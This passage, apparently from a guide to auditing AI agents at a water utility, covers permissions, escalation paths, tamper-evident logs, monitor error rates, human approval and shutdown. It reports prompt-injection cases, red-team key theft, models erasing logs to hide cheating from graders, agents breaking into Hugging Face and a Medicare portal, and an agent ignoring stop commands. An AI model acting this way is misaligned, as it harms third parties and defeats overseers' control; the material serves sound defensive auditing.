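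This can happen without anyone taking over a program. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment, and the agent treats it as an instruction (this is prompt injection, covered in a later section). The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only allowed it to read. The payment system receives a valid credential, so it makes the payment.

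The remedy is to send the user's limits along with the request and let each agent in the chain narrow but never widen them. An auditor can test this by having a junior employee ask the agent to do something the employee is not allowed to do directly. Large cloud companies' access systems can already restrict which tools an agent calls, but according to Surapani and colleagues, these systems do not yet establish whose task justifies a particular call.

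Security specialists differ on how much of a user's authority an agent should have. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* recommends matching the agent's permissions to those of the person who invokes it. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at the October conference that he would not want an agent to have his own privileges, MeriTalk reports. Giving the agent fewer permissions than its user is safer for the utility. A senior engineer may have permission to reprogram controllers, but an agent that plans her pump schedules does not need it. The agent should have only those of her permissions that its task requires.

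### Rules based on roles, attributes or tasks

The policy service needs rules, and operators can write them in several ways. The table applies three of them to the utility.

| Approach | Example of a rule | Main weakness | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Scheduling agents may set pump schedules | It allows the same actions whatever the circumstances | Low; a few roles to maintain |
| Attribute-based | A scheduling agent may lower a reservoir only if an authorised engineer asked and the level is above two metres | A wrong or forged fact leads to a wrong decision | A reliable source for every fact, and many combinations to test |
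| Task-based | This agent may change pumps 4 to 9 until 6 a.m. to refill one reservoir | Someone must turn a request in plain language into exact limits | A new permission for each task, and delays when the limits are too tight |

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) consider role-based permissions insufficient for agents, because an agent decides its actions as it goes and untrusted text can influence them. They recommend basing permissions on attributes instead. This works only if the attributes come from a source outside the model. If the agent itself reports which engineer asked for a change, the rule in the table restricts very little.

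Attributes also make rules harder to check. Five attributes with four possible values each produce 1,024 combinations, and few operators will have considered them all. Eykholt and colleagues saw the problem in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent whose rules apply at several levels and override one another in complicated ways. A user can write a valid rule that does not do what they intended, and an automated audit may find nothing wrong with it.

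Task-based rules come closest to least privilege but are the least mature. Some experimental systems derive the limits automatically from the user's request. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a system may misread an ambiguous request, and that a manipulated request may lead it to set limits that are too wide. They add that researchers have no agreed way to compare these systems. A fair comparison would count both the attacks and the legitimate actions that each system blocks.

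Surapani and colleagues favour combining roles, attributes and task permissions. At the utility, a role could exclude everything unrelated to scheduling, and the gateway could use attributes to decide ordinary requests. Engineers could issue task permissions for rare, risky jobs such as draining a reservoir for repairs. Ten such jobs a year would add little work, but engineers could not write a permission for each of 10,000 daily actions without automation.

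### Tracing a path through the utility

The utility's agent has 12 permissions. Five let it read the sensor history, weather forecasts, electricity prices, maintenance records and the crews' calendar. Four let it submit, view, change and withdraw pump schedules. The other three let it open, update and close maintenance tickets. None lets it reprogram a pump controller, a change that could remove the limits on a pump's speed.

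To find out whether the agent can do so indirectly, the auditor draws a graph in which each account, program and device is a point. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first can make the second do something, and its label lists the actions. The arrow from the gateway to the controllers, for example, is labelled "start, stop and set speed", because the gateway accepts no other commands. Without labels, the auditor would wrongly conclude that everything connected to a controller can reprogram it.

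The search starts at the agent and follows every arrow. One step away is the ticketing service, which forwards tickets marked "software" to a maintenance agent that installs updates on the utility's computers. The maintenance agent can publish updates on the patch server, and the patch server can install new programs on the pump controllers. These four steps form a path to the controllers that does not appear in anyone's list of permissions. The search continues until it reaches nothing new. A computer can search thousands of points in seconds, and can also search backwards from the controllers to find everyone who can reprogram them.

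Getting the arrows right takes much longer. Some come from account settings and firewall rules, but others exist only because one program acts on text that another wrote, as the maintenance agent does with tickets. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a graph of who gave authority to whom from a graph of where information flows. At the utility, nobody gave the scheduling agent any authority over the patch server, so the path appears only in the second graph. The auditor also needs an up-to-date plan of the plant, which ASD's ACSC (2025) calls a definitive record.

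A path on the graph may not work in practice, so the auditor should test it. On a spare controller, the auditor could have the agent open a ticket requesting a harmless update, such as a new display name, and see how far the request gets. The maintenance agent may refuse. But if it has a 99% chance of refusing each improper ticket, independently of the others, someone who submits 100 has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

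The utility can cut the path in four places.

| Link | What creates it | What happens if the utility cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to ticketing service | Permission to open tickets | Staff have to report failing pumps themselves |
| Ticketing service to maintenance agent | A rule that forwards "software" tickets | Staff have to sort requests for office computers too |
| Maintenance agent to patch server | An account that can publish updates for any device | Engineers publish updates for controllers; the agent can keep its access for office computers |
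| Patch server to controllers | A permanent connection into the plant network | Engineers update controllers from a separate server inside the plant |

The auditor should recommend cutting the link between the patch server and the controllers. Suppose a contractor's laptop can also publish updates on the patch server. Restricting the maintenance agent would leave the contractor's path open. Cutting the link closes both paths, and any others through that server that the auditor missed. Building a separate server may take months, so in the meantime the utility should restrict the maintenance agent's account, which it can do in an afternoon. Once the new server is in place, the auditor repeats the search, because the server adds new connections.

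The graph does not solve the problem of permissions that are reasonable individually but risky in combination. For example, the agent may be allowed to read maintenance records and to write tickets that outside contractors can see. Together, these permissions let it tell outsiders which pumps are about to fail. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combinations among the field's main unsolved problems.

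### The boundary of the plant network

Auditors would flag the patch server's permanent connection even if no agent could reach it. CISA and its partners advise against standing access for the AI, and they want data to leave the OT network in one direction, through intermediate storage that the operator audits. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from several other countries in January 2026, gives more detailed advice.

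NCSC and its partners recommend a buffer network between the office and the plant. The plant copies its historian to a second historian in the buffer network, and office systems read the copy. The utility's agent could work from the copy without connecting to the original. Outside staff who need to reach equipment in the plant connect to an intermediary in the buffer network, and the operator opens the connection only while they work.

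A firewall can enforce the one-way flow, but someone may later change its settings by mistake. A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, so no change of settings can reverse the flow. The diode does not check what the data contains. Operators sometimes install a second diode that points the other way, which opens the plant to incoming data again.

The utility's agent has to send pump schedules into the plant, so a link that only carries data out is not enough. The plant can still avoid accepting connections from outside if a program inside it collects the latest schedule from the buffer network every few minutes. This is not one-way transfer, because data still comes in, so the program has to inspect each file. NCSC and its partners advise accepting only data that matches an expected format. Here that could mean exactly 40 rows, each with a pump number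 and a permitted speed. A bad schedule could still pass this check, but the check would block a file containing a new program for a controller.

The auditor compares the firewall's rules with recorded traffic on both sides and looks for connections that someone opened for a supplier and forgot to close. The auditor also tries to contact each of the 40 controllers from the agent's computer, and every attempt should fail. Old controllers can crash when they receive unexpected traffic, so the auditor should agree the timing with the plant's engineers. NCSC and its partners warn that network diagrams may omit an unsecured radio link, so the auditor may need to walk around the site and look for antennas.

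NCSC and its partners describe their principles as goals, not minimum requirements. The auditor can therefore fail the utility for having a permanent connection only if the two sides agreed on audit criteria that prohibit one.

### What testers have found

Published tests suggest that many companies have not yet put the basic controls in place. In 2026 NVIDIA's security testers reported on six months of work on AI agents, most of them connected to a chat service. When they managed to exploit an agent, they usually found some of the same four failures:

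- The agent took instructions from people who should not have had access to it, in some cases any authorised user of the internal network.
- Its tools let it run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- It could read passwords and keys in plain text.

These failures make each other worse. An outsider who can instruct the agent can ask it for its keys, and an open network connection gives the outsider a way to take them. Blocking the connection helps, but NVIDIA reports that its testers could often get the keys through the chat. It advises keeping permanent keys out of the agent's reach.

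The testers also report that agents which ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Where the operator restricted outgoing connections, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. An auditor can use the list to decide where to look first, but NVIDIA does not say how many agents it tested or how often each failure occurred, and its own software is among the products it recommends.

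In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two commercial products to see whether they do better than open-source agents. One was an assistant that proposes fixes for reported software bugs. Its developers had restricted it to a list of approved commands, but some of these had little-known features that could start other programs. An outsider could write a bug report that got the assistant to run code on the company's servers. From there the testers reached storage that held other customers' code. An auditor who read the list would have approved it, so the auditor has to check what each permitted command can do.

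The other product let customers build their own agents and run code on the company's servers, but the company had not isolated that code properly. The testers found unrestricted outgoing connections, files left over from earlier sessions, and certificates and internal addresses that customers did not need. Two products are a small sample, though both came from companies with formal security reviews.

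The bug-fixing assistant's developers had relied on the monitoring that already protected their other applications. It did not flag the testers' activity because the requests came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

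## Checking logs and monitoring

An agent's permissions determine what it can do, but the auditor needs the log to find out what it did. The auditor also needs to test the monitoring to find out whether anyone would notice harm in time. The company behind the bug-fixing assistant had monitoring and still missed the intrusion, so confirming that logs and alarms exist is not enough.

### What a log has to contain

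Suppose one of the utility's reservoirs falls to 1.8 metres overnight, below the two-metre limit in the audit criteria. The auditor wants to know which schedule drained it, who the agent was acting for and whether anyone gave approval. The table lists what the log must contain, with invented entries.

| What to record | Example | What should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Scheduling agent, model version 4.1, acting for the night engineer | The service that checks the agent's key |
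| Inputs read | A level reading of 2.6 metres, a demand forecast and one email | The program that runs the model |
| Permission decision | Allowed under rule 12 | The policy service |
| Tool call | Run pumps 4 to 9 at 80% until 6 a.m. | The gateway |
| Result | Pumps started at 3:01 a.m.; level 1.8 metres at 6 a.m. | The controllers and the historian |
| Approval | Night supervisor, 2:58 a.m., for this schedule only | The approval system |

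Every entry also needs a timestamp. The entries come from different programs because the gateway can record which command it passed on, but only the controllers can record whether the pumps started.

One missing field can make a whole group of rules impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who compares a log with a rule may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that there is no way to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed any rule that requires approval, however many entries the log holds. The same problem arises if the log records that the agent called a database but omits the query.

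The log should also include refused requests. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent reads customer records and sends an email. The log omits that a policy check blocked the first draft and that a person approved a reworded one. Without those entries, the auditor can't distinguish a routine email from an attempt to get around the check. A missing approval entry could mean either that nobody approved the action or that the system failed to record the approval. Markers for the start and end of each approval step could help, though Nian and colleagues consider this problem unsolved.

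Many logs record an agent's actions but not the information the model had when it chose them. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe how this hides the cause of a failure. An agent that works for hours has to summarize its history to make room for new material, and in one set of tests the summaries kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. At the utility, an engineer might tell the agent at 6 p.m. to keep pump 7 below half speed. If a summary drops that instruction at midnight, the log will later show pump 7 at 80% but not why. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose that the software record which constraints each summary kept. In 240 test runs with planted faults, such records revealed violations that a log of tool calls alone missed.

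Existing logs often record much less than this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed the logs of existing agents to check them against rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so for any rule about the order of events, the researchers could only flag risky types of action. Shah and Kathrotia also cite a study in which the best of three methods for finding the step that caused a failure succeeded in only 14.2% of cases.

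In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also want logs to include the model's reasoning, such as the plans it rejected. This can help an auditor decide where to look, but the logged reasoning may not reflect why the model acted. The auditor should check it against other evidence, as they would a staff member's statement.

Bengio and colleagues expect the agent's developer to build the logging, and the operator to configure and protect it. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating system has to keep their logs consistent. The auditor should ask for one complete trail that crosses a company boundary, for example from the utility's gateway to the developer's servers and back. Surapani and colleagues say people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person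 delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all of this.

### Why the agent should not be able to write to the log

The agent in the first section deleted firewall logs because an employee asked it to tidy up. An agent might also change a log by mistake, because of hidden instructions in an email, or to conceal something. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want ordinary code around the model to write each entry to a store that the agent cannot modify.

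OpenAI found attempts of this kind when it investigated an incident described later in this section. Its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that an automated grader would not notice they had cheated on a task. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. (A later section covers agents that weakened their own monitoring.)

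To test the separation, the auditor uses the agent's account to try to edit an old entry, delete one and add a false one. All three attempts should fail. The auditor then searches the permission graph for indirect routes to the log, such as a backup program that can overwrite it and accepts requests from the agent. The auditor should also check which employees can delete entries, because an engineer who administers both the agent and its log could remove the evidence of a mistake.

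Some problems remain even if the agent cannot alter the stored logs. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker may steer an agent towards an unlogged route, or flood the log with so many events that the important ones are hard to find. Logs can also contain passwords and private data, so an intruder may want to read them. An operator can encrypt the full text and restrict who may open it, while keeping less sensitive fields available for routine checks.

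### A hash-chained log, step by step

A tamper-evident log is a record that reveals later changes to it. Operators usually build one with a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character gives a completely different one. For each new entry, the logging program calculates

h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

where r_i is the new entry, h_(i-1) is the hash stored with the previous entry, and H is the hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the latest hash depends on every entry in the log.

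In a small example, each entry is a pump's speed as a percentage of its rated speed, and the chain starts from h_0 = 1. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the new entry and dividing by 997. If the pump runs at 40%, then 110%, then 60%, the first hash is 31 × 1 + 40 = 71. For the second, 31 × 71 + 110 = 2,311, which leaves a remainder of 317. For the third, 31 × 317 + 60 = 9,887, which leaves 914.

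Someone later changes the 110 to 100 to hide that the pump ran too fast.

| Entry | Original speed | Stored hash | Speed after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 71 | 40 | 71 |
| 2 | 110 | 317 | 100 | 307 |
| 3 | 60 | 914 | 60 | 604 |

The auditor recalculates the chain and gets 307 for the second entry, but the log has 317. If the culprit also changes the 317 to 307, the third hash no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. With this simple formula, the culprit could instead look for a false entry, such as 1,107, that gives the same hash. Real logs use functions like SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible outputs, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same output.

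Someone who controls the whole log can still replace every later hash. A computer can recalculate 10,000 hashes in a fraction of a second, and the new chain will be valid. The protection depends on a copy of the latest hash that this person cannot change. For instance, the utility could send the latest hash to its regulator every hour, and the auditor could compare those copies with the recalculated chain. This would also reveal whether someone had deleted entries from the end of the log, which otherwise leaves a valid chain. Changes to entries logged since the last copy, up to about 417 at the agent's pace, could go unnoticed.

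Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can change entries without detection. At level 1, the system prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, so that an outsider can verify the log without relying on the operator's system. Signatures are much less useful if the signing key is on the same computer as the log, because an intruder there could sign false entries.

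The added delay is a weak reason to avoid these measures. Nian and colleagues report on a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which would total about 83 seconds a day for the utility's 10,000 actions.

A hash chain protects an entry only after the program has written it. If a faulty sensor reports 60% while the pump runs at 110%, the chain will preserve the error. It also can't reveal an action that no program recorded.

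### Checking that the log is complete

An auditor can't find unrecorded actions by reading only the log, so the auditor starts from events known from other sources and looks for each one in the log. The pump controllers may keep their own list of starts and stops, electricity meters show when large motors ran, and repair crews remember nights when something unusual happened. These sources should not depend on the program that writes the log, or the same fault could affect both the log and the sources used to check it.

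If an auditor picks 60 pump starts at random from the controllers' own memory and finds all 60 in the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log is missing fewer than about 5% of such events. But in a system that takes 10,000 actions a day, 5% would still be 500 missing entries. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 events, so it makes sense to have a computer compare all the controllers' records with the log. If the controllers received 3,000 commands in a day and the log shows 2,990, ten commands went unrecorded or reached the pumps by another route.

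The auditor can also create test events, such as a schedule that the gateway should refuse, and check that each appears in the logs with the right details. Some of these events should use unusual routes, like the path through the ticketing service in the previous section. The auditor also needs to check that the clocks agree. If the gateway's clock is two minutes ahead of the controllers', about 14 of the agent's actions fall within that gap, and the auditor may match a pump start to the wrong command.

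The auditor then works in the other direction, from the log to the plant. If an entry records that pump 7 stopped at 4 a.m., the auditor checks whether its motor stopped drawing power then. This catches false entries, which the search for missing entries would not catch.

When no log survives, investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of what happened. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed about 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. But the method can't show whether an action followed the rules, and the operator has to install it in advance.

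### How auditable today's agents are

Limited evidence suggests that many current agents would be hard to audit in their default form. Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of which the scanner rated as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool used by the agent accepted input from the model without checking it.

Nian and colleagues note that these findings are security problems rather than direct measurements of auditability. But an attacker who can take over an agent's tools may also be able to corrupt the records they produce. The scanner read the code without running the agents and placed only 134 of the findings in its highest confidence category, so the total probably includes some false alarms.

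*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) scored 13 open-source agents on auditability, meaning whether someone could reconstruct an incident afterwards. The scores were based on what each agent logs, how long the records last, how well they resist tampering, and whether the project tracks changes to the agent's instructions and tools. Coding agents scored highest, but averaged only 34.6 out of 100. Agents that answer questions from retrieved documents scored lowest, at 21.0.

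Thirteen agents are a small sample, and the scores depend on each project's own declarations. The scores also apply only to the agents as published. The utility could take an agent with a low score and add a gateway that logs every command, so its auditor has to examine the installed system. A low score still means that the operator needed to add a lot, and it's worth asking who did so.

### What a monitor's error rates mean in practice

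A log of 10,000 actions a day is too long for anyone to read, so operators use a monitor, a program that examines each action and raises an alarm if the action looks harmful. The monitor is often another AI model.

Suppose one of the 10,000 actions is harmful, and the utility's monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The 9,999 harmless actions then produce about 100 false alarms a day, while the harmful one produces 0.95 of an alarm on average. Only about 0.94% of the alarms are real, even though the monitor's error rates sound low.

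If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the staff need about 17 hours a day, or three full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. The work would also be discouraging, because someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it, much like the supervisor who approved 600 requests in one night, would be right 99% of the time. If harmful actions happened once a month instead of once a day, only about one alarm in 3,200 would be real.

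Catching more harmful actions barely changes this, since only 1% of alarms would be real even if the monitor caught all of them. Cutting the false alarm rate helps much more, and adding a second monitor can too. The second monitor in the table is assumed to catch 90% of harmful actions, wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and make its mistakes independently of the first.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real |
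|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| First monitor, with its false alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 95% | 10 | 8.7% |
| Second monitor checks the first one's alarms | 85.5% | 5 | 15% |
| Alarm if either monitor flags the action | 99.5% | 595 | 0.2% |

A second monitor can therefore reduce the workload or catch more harm, but these simple arrangements cannot do both. The operator has to choose, and the auditor should ask whether that choice was deliberate. The figures also assume that the monitors make mistakes independently. If both use the same underlying model, they may miss the same actions, and the last arrangement might still catch only 95%.

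The utility would do better to handle alarms on its most dangerous actions separately. Suppose only 50 actions a day could drain a reservoir or burst a main, and the harmful action is always one of them. If only alarms on those 50 go straight to staff, they will get about one false alarm every two days from the first monitor, and about two-thirds of the alarms they get will be real. The gateway could hold each of these flagged actions until someone has looked at it. Alarms on the other 9,950 actions, about 100 a day, can go to a slower review, perhaps once a day. This works only if the utility has identified the dangerous actions correctly, so the auditor should check some of the actions the utility classed as harmless.

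Automatic blocking can also stop legitimate actions. The program with the 8.3-millisecond delay stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless tool calls. At that rate, it would delay or refuse about 120 legitimate actions a day at the utility, some of which might be needed to keep the pressure up.

The auditor shouldn't simply accept the 95% figure either, because the supplier may have measured it on attacks unlike those the utility faces. The auditor can check it by planting harmful-looking requests in a test copy of the system. If the monitor catches 19 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%, so a useful estimate takes hundreds of varied examples. Reading a sample of unflagged actions helps less, since a sample of 300 would probably contain no harmful ones.

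### From alert to response: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report describes in unusual detail what its staff noticed and when.

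| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents breaking the rules of their test environment | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not see how serious this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised another alert after an internal service failed | Responders took the service offline and made repairs; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
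| 11 to 13 July | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | It did not detect the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | The next day it asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Monitoring raised a further alert | Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

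OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly identified the source. They seem to have let the run continue because they could explain the alert, although the evaluation itself was causing the problem. After the second alert, they repaired the service and restarted the tests within two days. Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the agents, a period in which the utility's agent would take about 2,300 actions.

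OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and has changed its rules. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

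The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That page alone would not have been enough, since staff already had earlier alerts and let the work continue. The pausing rule seems more important, because staff now need a reason to let the activity continue.

The utility could adopt a similar rule only for a few severe alarms. At 30 minutes each, 100 false alarms a day would take 50 hours to investigate, and the agent would spend most of its time paused. The utility would also need a safe way to run its pumps during each pause.

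To test how staff respond to alarms, the auditor can trigger a realistic one at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, with a senior manager's agreement but without telling the people on duty. The auditor records how long they take to answer, decide what to do and stop the agent. The auditor also checks a sample of old alerts to see who closed each one and why, paying particular attention to reasons like "caused by a test".

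### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government found no sign that the agent had reached personal records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Both OpenAI and the agency were slow to respond.

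The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the first access to the email, using the United States date of 18 June for the access.

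ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach.

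The email went to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes. They saw it on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to check the claim on Monday. On Tuesday they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability, and the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

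Much of this delay arose because OpenAI waited about a month for a fuller account and the agency had no quick way to separate an urgent message from a hoax. An auditor could send a harmless test report to the utility's public security address on a Friday evening and see when someone responds. The auditor should also check that the contract with the developer sets a deadline for reporting incidents, names a person to call and requires notice even before the developer has all the facts. Australia is considering a legal duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

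OpenAI could find the breach two months later because it had kept records of its agents' activity. It has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, which costs more than $500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations. The organisations it contacts need old records too. If the utility deleted its logs after 60 days and then received a warning like the one sent to Services Australia, it would have no evidence of its own to compare with the developer's account.

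## Checking that people can stop the AI and run the plant without it

Logs and alarms prevent harm only if someone can act on them in time. The auditor therefore checks whether people can refuse a dangerous action, stop the agent while it is working and keep the water flowing afterwards.

### Who decides, and what the approver sees

ASD's ACSC and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They recommend approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to undo, such as resetting a system or deleting important records. At the utility, the auditor finds out which program sorts the requests. If the agent labels its own requests "routine" or "needs approval", one wrong label lets a request bypass the supervisor. To test this, the auditor has the agent submit a schedule that would take a reservoir almost down to two metres,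 labelled "routine", and checks that the gateway still holds it for approval.

The sorting rule can also miss harm that builds up in steps. Suppose the utility requires approval for any schedule that lowers a reservoir by more than 0.5 metres. Five schedules that each lower it by 0.4 metres would together lower it by two metres without anyone's approval.

People who approve an agent's actions face the same problem when they see only the latest step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside accountant only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the accountant. The request seems fine because the recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless.

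In an experiment to find out what helps, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
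| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, but showing more than a short description has a large benefit. At the utility, a supervisor would learn very little from "run pump 7 at 80% until 6 a.m." A better screen would also show that the reservoir will fall to 2.1 metres and that an engineer asked at 6 p.m. to keep pump 7 below half speed. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

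### The time available for each request

If 2% of the agent's 10,000 daily actions need approval, operators will have 200 requests a day to review. One operator working an eight-hour shift with no breaks or other duties would have 2.4 minutes for each, and requests that arrive at night would have to wait until morning. With three shifts, each operator would get about 67 requests and have about seven minutes for each.

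The volunteers needed far less than 2.4 minutes, but they only had to read a screen. A supervisor who checks the demand forecast and phones a repair crew might need ten minutes per request, which allows 48 requests in a shift. That is close to the 50 actions a day that could drain a reservoir or burst a main in the previous section's example. It would make sense for the supervisor to review only those 50 and for the gateway to decide the rest by fixed rules.

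Rules on what the AI may do have to allow or forbid an action outright, not leave the decision to a supervisor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, deleting and the like, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The auditor should count how many of the utility's rules only refer the decision to a supervisor.

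### How often people refuse

The approval log shows how many requests each supervisor refused and how long each decision took. A low refusal rate is a warning sign but doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They seem to read plans more critically than single commands.

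Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product that contains this check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a utility's staff would. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

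Experts also accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Training may not prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that among 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

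People do not always defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may partly explain why they deferred less than the radiologists. For the riskiest actions, the utility could likewise have supervisors write down the pump settings they expect before they see the agent's proposal.

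Operators may also be less likely to refuse an AI's action if refusing takes more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correction took extra work. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation, the auditor should recommend making the two equally easy.

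The auditor also cannot assume that a supervisor who spent time on a request checked the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who oversaw coding agents ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they were likely to find the defect. The auditor can test supervisors more directly by planting harmful requests in the approval queue and counting how many they refuse. The gateway is set to block these requests even if a supervisor approves them.

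### The dispute over constant human involvement

At the October 2026 conference mentioned earlier, US officials disagreed about how involved people can stay in the work AI tools do. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop, MeriTalk reports. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies, after cutbacks and with limited contract support, could keep a person involved at every step. He would let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

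CISA and its partners give reasons to side with Phogat. People can supply context that the AI lacks, and regular involvement maintains the skills they need in an emergency. But the workload and the experiments support Rojas's position on routine actions. His alternative is weaker for actions that nobody can undo, because a report that a water main has burst comes too late to prevent the damage.

### Shutdown and fallback drills

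An AI agent may not stop when told to. Yan describes a safety researcher who had instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, includes other agents that continued after users tried to interrupt them, and some that finished before anyone could react.

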